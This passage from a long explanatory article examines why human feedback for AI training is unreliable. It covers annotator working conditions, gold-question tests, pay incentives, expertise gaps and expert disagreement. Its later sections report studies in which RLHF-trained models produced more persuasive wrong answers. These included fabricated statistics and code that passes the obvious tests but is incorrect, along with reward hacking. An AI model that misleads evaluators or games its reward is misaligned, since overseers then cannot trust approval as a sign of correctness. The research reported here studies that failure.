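The 87% is everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who meet such a task once a month. The four answers add up to 96%, so the 87% also includes a few people the breakdown leaves out. A smaller but still large share, 46%, face one every week. Only 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective.

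Newer accounts describe similar conditions. Victoria, as Bianet calls the communications expert who told it in 2026 about shorter task times and unpaid overruns, was annotating for a project at a leading AI lab. The number of workers on the project tripled at about the same time. New tasks disappeared within seconds, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks combined. Her colleagues worried openly that one poorly rated task could get them removed. When tasks are this scarce, an annotator who spends 12 minutes on one may lose the next to someone faster.

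### Annotators who use AI or choose at random

Letting a chatbot do the task is a quicker way to finish before the timer runs out. At $1.25 per task, an annotator who pastes each output into a chatbot and submits its answer makes $75 an hour at one task a minute.

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had been fired for using AI, and one said it happens "all the time". Another showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor admitted to using AI and said the work had brought no joy.

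The accounts are anonymous, and nobody knows how many people use AI without getting caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

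Reviewers who check for AI use may not use AI themselves, not even Grammarly, or detection software, which their instructions call unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. An annotator with a short timer therefore has to work quickly without seeming suspiciously fast, while someone using a chatbot can hide their speed by waiting a few minutes before submitting. Reviewers also may not tell annotators why they suspect them, because the instructions say that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reasons must also make it harder for an honest annotator to answer the accusation.

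Other managers have encouraged AI use. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI at GlobalLogic, said managers wanted as many data points as possible and told annotators to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of spending an hour on research.

A chatbot may do some of these tasks better than a hurried person would. Given the code, it might even detect that nothing refreshes the saved sales figures. But the developer has paid for human judgment and doesn't know which labels came from a model. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their labels will contain the same mistakes, and their agreement rate will rise.

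Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating the same material. That is probably right in the aggregate. If annotators normally pick the better answer 80% of the time, and 5% of labels come from people choosing at random, accuracy falls to 78.5%. If those people instead try to pick the worse answer and succeed 80% of the time, it falls to 77%.

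On some comparisons, conscientious annotators can do more damage than people who answer at random. If most of them prefer the frozen sales report because it opens faster, they will choose the honest report less often than someone tossing a coin would.

### Gold questions

Companies use gold questions to find annotators who aren't paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a simple model of such a person. The annotator attends to any given comparison with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise picks an answer at random. If careful work gets a gold question right 90% of the time, then:

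expected score = 0.9η + 0.5(1 − η)

A careful annotator (η = 1) scores 90% on average. One who attends to only half the tasks and guesses on the rest averages 70%, because guesses are right half the time. The next table shows how often each would pass a test with an 80% pass mark.

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | Careful annotator passes | Half-attentive annotator passes | Pure guesser passes |
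|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 8% | under 0.01% |

More than a third of half-attentive annotators pass a ten-question test. Short tests are also unfair to careful people if one failure means removal. A careful annotator who takes a ten-question test every week has a 58% chance of failing at least once in 12 weeks, compared with 11% for a weekly 50-question test.

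A company could instead have an expert recheck a sample of ordinary tasks, but that needs far more of them, because good annotators and experts often disagree. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, the two give the same label at this rate:

agreement rate = (1 + *c*η)/2

Here *c* measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean towards the same answer. On the gold questions above, *c* is 0.8, which gives the same 90% and 70%. If the choice is close, and the annotator and the expert favour the same answer but would each pick it only 70% of the time, *c* is 0.16. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a half-attentive one 54%. To pass at least 80% of careful annotators and no more than 5% of half-attentive ones, a company would need about 30 gold questions but nearly 1,000 close comparisons.

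Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels would need rechecking in four public preference datasets. On three of them, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 rechecked labels per annotator to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. It needed far fewer on the fourth, where most choices were clear. The researchers point out that a company with enough experts to recheck several hundred labels per annotator every week could have those experts do the labelling, but would then need a way to check the experts.

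Their alternative is to measure self-consistency on repeated tasks. In the model, annotators repeat their label with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of the time they are attentive and δ is the chance that an attentive annotator has no settled view and in effect guesses. This avoids penalising people for unusual tastes, but the company has to know δ. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would roughly fit people who were always attentive with a δ of 0.64, or people who were attentive 40% of the time with a δ of 0.1.

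Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary task. They tested 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Some of the gold questions were real comparisons with a clear answer, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared annotators who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary tasks when the gold questions were real comparisons; following an obvious instruction mostly shows that an annotator noticed the test.

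If a bonus depends on passing a test, annotators also have a reason to work just hard enough to pass, and a longer test makes it safer to skip some of the work. On 100 gold questions with a pass mark of 80, an annotator who ignores one task in eight still passes about 93% of the time. Pay that rises steadily with the score removes the pass mark, and Liu, Wang and colleagues show that it approaches the ideal arrangement faster than an all-or-nothing bonus does as tests get longer.

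Gold questions still don't test whether someone can spot a subtle perverse solution. An annotator may get all ten right because one answer in each pair is plainly rude or wrong, and then approve the stale report. The way companies choose the questions can make the problem worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest picking the comparisons a reward model is most certain about, then having human experts filter them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. But a reward model trained on careless approvals might be very confident that the faster report is better. If the experts don't catch this, an annotator who enters a test sale and objects to the faster report will fail the gold question.

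### Paying people to agree

When nobody knows the right answers, a company can score annotators by how often they agree with each other. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen that compared incentives for online workers. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. A penalty for disagreeing with other workers raised this by almost half an answer, while social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

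A penalty for disagreement can improve ordinary work, but it also penalizes anyone who notices what others miss. If each annotator has a 20% chance of noticing the stale figures, there is a 64% chance that two colleagues of an annotator who objects will both have approved the report, so an annotator who understands the scheme does better to keep quiet.

Another scheme in the experiment, the Bayesian Truth Serum, did about as well as the penalty and avoids this problem in principle. Annotators give their own answers and predict those of others, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out more common than predicted. If annotators expect 5% of their colleagues to reject the report and 20% do, those who rejected it are rewarded. But the scheme needs a fair number of annotators per output, and many projects collect only one label.

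### Whether higher pay improves quality

Raising pay may increase the number of labels without improving their quality. In two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers who were paid more did more work but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. However, paying workers for completing a set quota produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent rate per piece.

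Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, which used a task much closer to reviewing. A thousand Mechanical Turk workers were paid a base of $0.50 to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 spelling errors that the researchers had inserted. Some workers received no bonus, some received an extra $1 regardless of performance, and some received an extra $1 if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found. Both kinds of bonus led workers to find about 1.3 more errors on average. The accuracy bonus brought total pay to $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus, because not everyone earned it.

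People may have worked harder to protect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work and pay nothing. When Ho and colleagues promised payment to anyone who found a single error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors than they did without that promise. Higher pay gives people more to lose from a rejection, so those who are unsure how good their work has to be will take more care. Extra pay changed little in Mason and Watts' experiments, perhaps because the instructions made it clearer what was good enough. If this explanation is right, the threat of removal probably makes annotators more careful about faults they expect a reviewer to notice.

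In the proofreading task, a $0.05 bonus had no visible effect, but across the range tested, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more errors found. Requiring workers to find 100% of the errors that others found brought no significant improvement, possibly because some workers gave up.

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports that the size of an accuracy reward made no difference by itself, but that quality and effort rose when the reward went up between two similar tasks and fell when it went down. Cutting the paid time partway through a project, as Victoria's client did, might therefore reduce effort more than a short timer set from the start. No one seems to have tested this on annotators.

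These experiments used small tasks and casual workers, and comparable trials with people who judge AI outputs for a living are hard to find. But Ho and colleagues also tried accuracy bonuses on other tasks, and the differences between those tasks are informative.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did an accuracy bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | Yes |
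| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | Not significantly |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No |

The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of it right. The speech was hard enough that workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, and offering a bonus didn't help workers make out more of them. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only where extra effort produces better work, and suggest that clients first run a small trial to see whether people who take longer do better.

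A trial like that on the stale sales report would probably give mixed results, because extra paid time would mainly help annotators who already suspect a problem with the saved file.

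## What annotators cannot judge for lack of expertise

The expertise gap is the difference between what an annotator knows and what judging the output correctly requires. Extra time doesn't help an annotator who has read the decisive line but doesn't know what it means. People often confuse this gap with carelessness, because either can lead an annotator to approve a faulty output. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same person with unlimited time, full pay and a good night's sleep. A careless annotator would now probably find the fault, while one who lacked the knowledge would approve the output again.

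Anyone can check the dose in the lisinopril answer in Google's guidelines for its chatbot Bard by looking up the usual one. But if the user had mentioned that she was pregnant, a pharmacist would reject the answer at once, because lisinopril can harm a foetus. An annotator who checked only the dose would judge the answer correct. A web search would reveal the danger, but the annotator would have to know to search for it.

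Some tasks require less knowledge because the annotator has the evidence on screen. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task in which contractors saw Bard's answer next to sentences from its sources. Google warned them that answers often misrepresented the sources or added to them. Spotting a mismatch between two texts takes little medical training, but comparing them won't reveal a danger that both leave out.

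Judging the stale sales report takes a programmer's knowledge of the code and a sales manager's knowledge of how people use the report. An annotator with a computer science degree may have only the first.

### Skilled people outside their own field

Rein and colleagues (2023) measured the expertise gap while building *GPQA*, a science test for AI models. They paid people who had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for one, to write difficult four-option multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field and equally qualified people from other fields then tried to answer them. The outsiders could search the web freely but not ask an AI model, and they earned a bonus for right answers. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would get 25%. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes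 they recognised afterwards.

If people either know an answer or guess, these scores imply that the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. If annotators with the same knowledge compared a right answer with a wrong one, and guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the outsiders would choose the right answer 56% of the time and the specialists 77%. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one, so both figures may be too low, but the outsiders had more time than almost any task timer allows.

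The questions are not typical of what people ask chatbots. Rein and colleagues paid writers extra for questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong, so the results show how wide the gap between the two groups can be but don't establish its usual size. Specialists also got many of the hard questions in their own field wrong.

### What people judge when they cannot check

An annotator who can't tell whether an answer is true still has to submit a label. They can see how long the answer is, how confident it sounds, how well it reads and how neatly it is laid out. These features are some evidence that the answer is true, since people who know a subject often write about it fluently, but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

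In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much the confidence and complexity of an output affect annotators. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of online workers marked each output for errors, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often they and the workers found factual errors, excluding refusals.

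| How the model had to write | Researchers found an error | Workers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Authoritatively | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| In simple language | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| In complex language | 18.6% | 4.4% |

The authoritative answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet the workers found fewer than a third as many errors in them. Even if every output the workers flagged contained an error, their miss rate was at least 43% for cautious answers, 79% for answers written without an instruction, and 91% for authoritative ones. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the researchers' error rates are based on about a dozen errors each and could easily be off by several percentage points. The cautious answers were shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Complex language did not significantly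 change how many factual errors the workers reported.

The researchers' main advantage over the workers was probably care rather than expertise, since they specialised in language models, not in the subjects of the articles and guides. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for a pair of outputs and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They also overlooked repetition, which takes no training to see. They found it in 1.2% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

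Few of the workers can have been clicking at random, though. Hosking and colleagues mixed in outputs that answered a different request, and the workers rated these lower than the output beside them more than 97% of the time. The workers also reported more factual errors in these outputs, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence each separate judgment. If so, a confident and well-organised answer may look accurate before the annotator has checked any claims.

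How assertive an output sounded also affected its overall quality score. The correlation between the two was 0.68, though part of this may arise because good answers sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues estimated that, among the types of error, refusing a request lowered the score the most and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores could learn to sound assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, did sound more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, but the models differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

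*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with AI judges that could use tools to check facts. On long factual answers, the AI judges' choices matched the correct labels more often than the human annotators' did. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as likely reasons. If a program can find the relevant facts, a person with enough time could probably have found many of them too.

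Presentation may also explain a result in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026). Participants read notes by a human and by an AI model on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with the two sets of notes about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's. The researchers attribute this preference to the AI's style and structure. However, participants also tended to rate the AI's corrections higher and the human's identifications higher, so some may have cared more about corrections.

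Length is harder to assess because a longer answer can be better. Some of the longer legal drafts in Yang and colleagues' study may have been. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer outputs until repetition became a problem.

Some annotators look past the surface. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared mathematical solutions on five dimensions, including conciseness. They sometimes agreed on a verdict that went against word counts and similar statistics, and they often preferred one solution on some dimensions and the other on the rest. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that they read the solutions. The evidence comes from a review of clear-cut cases, though, so it doesn't show how often annotators resist surface cues in difficult ones.

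### Rating the parts one understands

Annotators could avoid some of these errors by skipping subjects they don't know. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted this option for contractors at GlobalLogic who rated its Gemini models. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions of the rule. Contractors who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" previously had to skip the task. The new rule was to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", and to add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor who could previously have skipped a question about law.

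Google replied that raters give feedback on style, format and other matters, not only content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. This is a fair answer if Google uses the labels that way. Someone who has never written a program can still tell whether an explanation of code is readable, and without such raters Google might get few opinions on the style of technical answers.

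If the annotator's note stays with the label, a developer can treat the label as an opinion on style and ignore it when measuring accuracy. Without the note, a 5 rating for clear layout looks the same as a 5 from someone who checked the code. Aggregating the ratings wouldn't help if most raters share a preference for confident answers.

The old rule had a weakness too, because annotators can skip a task for lack of expertise only if they realise they lack it. Most people would recognise a question about quantum chemistry as outside their field. But the stale sales report looks like an ordinary web page, and an annotator who has used dozens of such reports would see no reason to skip it. The problem extends beyond Google, since 46% of respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey got tasks at least weekly that they weren't adequately trained for.

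### Trained annotators and outsiders

Developers can also train annotators or hire better-qualified ones. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of answers, covering subjects including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. One group was highly educated in-house annotators who had gone through several rounds of training, and the other was outside annotators hired from the general public. For each pair, each group chose the better answer or called the two equal.

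The outsiders and the trained group gave the same label 70% of the time and picked opposite winners 4.5% of the time, or in about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, about 53 pairs, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie. Yan and colleagues don't report which group called the ties. If it was the outsiders, they may have missed faults that the trained group saw, or the trained group may have given weight to trivial differences.

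There was no answer key to show which group was right. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups had disagreed about them. It matched the trained group 64% of the time and the outsiders 44%. This mildly supports the trained group, although GPT-4 may just have the same preferences. The trained annotators were experts in annotation, which wouldn't necessarily help them judge a proof or a drug dose.

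### Whether professionals agree

Developers have therefore turned to people with professional credentials. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, to write tasks based on their own work. They required at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks to the full set.

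Professionals in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without being told which came from a model and which from a person, though stylistic quirks sometimes revealed which was the model's. They had the original request and up to 17 reference files. A comparison took more than an hour on average, far more time than most annotators have.

Even GDPval's professional graders agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time, counting half a point when one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would have scored 56%. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed slightly more often, at 72.6%, though the tasks and the treatment of ties were different. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, professionals may therefore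 agree less, even if they are as careful as before.

Part of the disagreement was probably about taste, because graders also considered style, format and aesthetics. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly good at layout. GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check both correctness and layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The graders weren't necessarily being superficial, since a client would also care whether a slide is legible. But a professional's overall preference doesn't show whether they found every factual error.

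Grading like this takes too much time to use for routine labels. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, those 1,980 comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work.

HealthBench, an OpenAI test of how well models answer health questions, gives a more detailed picture of professional disagreement. Physicians judged whether an answer met a particular criterion, a narrower question than which of two documents is better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, usually two to a case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged 77% of criteria met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

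How particular physicians judged particular cases accounted for 81.8% of the variation in labels. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that physicians agreed more on questions within their own specialty, such as cardiologists judging questions about the heart. However, the physicians were anonymous, so the researchers inferred each one's specialty from the subjects that physician usually judged. They acknowledge that this method could have missed a real effect.

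The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, whereas real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no detectable difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not bring experts close to unanimity. Still, the finding suggests some experts disagree because they lack information about the case rather than medical knowledge. A programmer judging the stale sales report is in a similar position if nobody has said how the manager uses it.

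Physicians agreed most about clearly good and clearly bad answers and least about borderline ones. Using the same labels to measure both answer quality and disagreement exaggerates this pattern, but a weaker version remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for that. Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. In a study Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for a borderline type of abnormality.

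Expertise is still useful. Two pharmacists may disagree about the tone of an answer but both reject one that recommends lisinopril in pregnancy. Hiring professionals should reduce the miss rate most for faults like that, which anyone with the right training recognises. It helps less when a fault is borderline or depends on information the professional doesn't have, and an agreement rate averages over both kinds of fault.

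### Experts who vetted a coding test

Experts can also fail to apply knowledge they have. SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. Some of its problems were unfair. For example, a description might omit something the tests required, so a correct fix would fail. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI asked 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 problems for such flaws. The developers judged test problems rather than AI outputs, but the work was similar to code review.

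The screening was stricter than in most annotation projects. Developers had to pass an entry test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers reviewed each problem separately, and OpenAI discarded the problem if any of them reported a serious flaw. OpenAI chose this rule because reviewers can easily miss a flaw, and accepted that it would discard some good problems too. The process removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

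Eighteen months later, OpenAI had engineers look again at 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

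In one of these problems, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. In another problem, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others. An experienced programmer can understand both flaws in a minute once someone points them out. The developers weren't necessarily familiar with the software, which may have made some flaws harder to see, but finding these two mainly required comparing the tests with the description line by line.

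The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model fail, so selecting problems by failure also selects for bad tests. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the share for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes.

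The 82 known flaws give a rough idea of how often the first reviewers missed flaws. If all of the roughly 1,160 problems they discarded were truly flawed, and both groups of reviewers had the same standard for a serious flaw, the screening let through at least 82 of about 1,240 flawed problems, or 6.6%. Three reviewers who miss flaws independently would let through that share if each missed about 40%. If only half of the discarded problems were truly flawed, each reviewer would have missed about 50%. These figures are averages over flaws that surely varied in difficulty, from some that almost every reviewer would catch to others that hardly any would.

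If OpenAI had followed the majority instead, three reviewers who each miss 40% of flaws would have let through 35% of them. OpenAI could act on a single objection because it had more problems than it needed and lost little by discarding a good one.

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, which matter more for subtle perverse solutions. A lenient test accepts a fix that doesn't work, so models tend to pass it, and the problem ends up among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. In 2024, the developers rated each problem on whether its description was unclear and whether its tests rejected valid solutions. They could report that a test was easy to cheat only in a free-text box for other issues.

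## Experiments on how often people accept wrong outputs

To measure a miss rate directly, a researcher needs outputs already known to be right or wrong, and people who don't know which are which. The developers who screened SWE-bench had no answer key, so the estimate that each missed about 40% of the flaws depends on a later audit and several assumptions. Wen and colleagues knew whether every output was correct, and they set time limits similar to those annotators report.

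### Three minutes to read, ten minutes to check a program

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at seeming right. For the reading task, they used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and the researchers paired it with the most tempting wrong answer. For the programming task, they used problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

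For each task, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate good answers and then trained it further with RLHF. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per dataset. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had each judge ten practice arguments. They kept 35 and dropped the least accurate, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, after removing some who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's and others who wrote careless tests.

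Readers were also well paid, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, for at most three minutes' work. Even a reader who was wrong every time would have made $30 an hour, twice the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of US annotators.

The readers had much less time than the students, who had ten minutes per program and used a little over nine. The readers had three minutes and typically used all of it. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes nearly 16 minutes to read at an average speed. In three minutes they could read less than a fifth of it, so they had to search for the relevant part and hope to recognise it.

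| Task | Reward used in RLHF | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading | Reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, people's approval rate for the model's outputs rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on reading tasks and 14.3 points on programming tasks. The outputs were hardly more often correct, so a developer who tracked only approval would have concluded that the training had worked when it had barely improved correctness.

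Each miss rate covers only about 100 questions, which the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With one verdict per question, chance could easily move a single rate by ten points, but rises of 18 to 24 points are harder to explain that way. A few gullible people don't explain the rises either, since nine of the ten students made more errors on the post-RLHF outputs, as did over 70% of the readers in both setups.

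Random guessing on the reading task would give a wrong verdict half the time. The readers did somewhat better than that before the model was trained with RLHF, but worse than that after RLHF with the reward model built for the task. This means that whatever they found in three minutes after RLHF tended to point towards the wrong verdict, which corresponds to a negative *v* in the drift-diffusion model.

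The students' bonuses may have led them to hide some of their doubts. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. A student with a probability *p* of being right could expect 1 + 8*p* dollars at 100% confidence and 2 + 2*p* at 75%, so claiming certainty paid better whenever *p* was above one in six. Saying "unsure" never paid better than guessing. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage that answer, and they warn against reading the confidence labels as probabilities. Not all the students maximized their expected bonus, since most of the extra approvals of wrong programs came at 75% confidence. But an undecided student had a financial reason to choose a verdict, whereas in ordinary work the same person might have been able to send the program to a colleague.

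### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The student annotators put at least as much effort into checking programs generated after RLHF as into those generated before it. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the later programs and 540 seconds on the earlier ones, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, with more variety.

RLHF had changed the outputs. Before RLHF, wrong arguments on the reading task were often easy to spot. In some, the model defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, and in some it cited evidence irrelevant to the question. After RLHF, the wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more plausible, and their reasoning errors were subtler. One reader approved a wrong answer because of supporting statistics that the model had made up.

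Incorrect programs that the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test a student wrote, while many of those it wrote after RLHF passed all three to five. One student declared a program certainly correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The post-RLHF programs also contained fewer of the careless mistakes that students looked for first, and they were harder to follow, so students relied more on testing.

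These programs are fairly close to subtle perverse solutions. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in the pilot study wrote simple tests. So the training favoured programs that passed the checks a person would think of, much as the stale sales report passes when a manager tries the page and adds up the regions.

This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match, and different students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. The students' verdicts correlated less with the full set of tests, at 0.49, than with each other, as one would expect of people who use the same shortcuts.

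In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. On the 160 questions they tested, correctness rose and the miss rate increased far less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the explanations, which stayed unconvincing, and readers often said they were unsure. Whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more persuasive therefore depends on what the reward can detect.

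### The dispute over the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally meant to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). When they repeated the training for the reading task, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

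Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause in the code and found two problems. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as not containing enough information to determine the answer. In those cases the model could only guess an answer and argue persuasively for it.

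The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have led the model to write dense code. If so, an arbitrary setting may partly explain why students found the later programs so hard to read.

To test the effect of the missing text, they reran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could take in a whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The reward also rose, so the model was no longer getting worse at the task while earning a higher reward.

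They then put the old restrictions back and kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured instead of doing the task) did not return. The missing story therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but the newer model or the reasoning step may have ended the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible, which goes further than their results. They couldn't do more runs to settle this because each took eight specialised processors about three days.

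Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full text. They accepted that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on whole documents, but said many other companies still cut texts short. They maintained that nobody intended the model to mislead.

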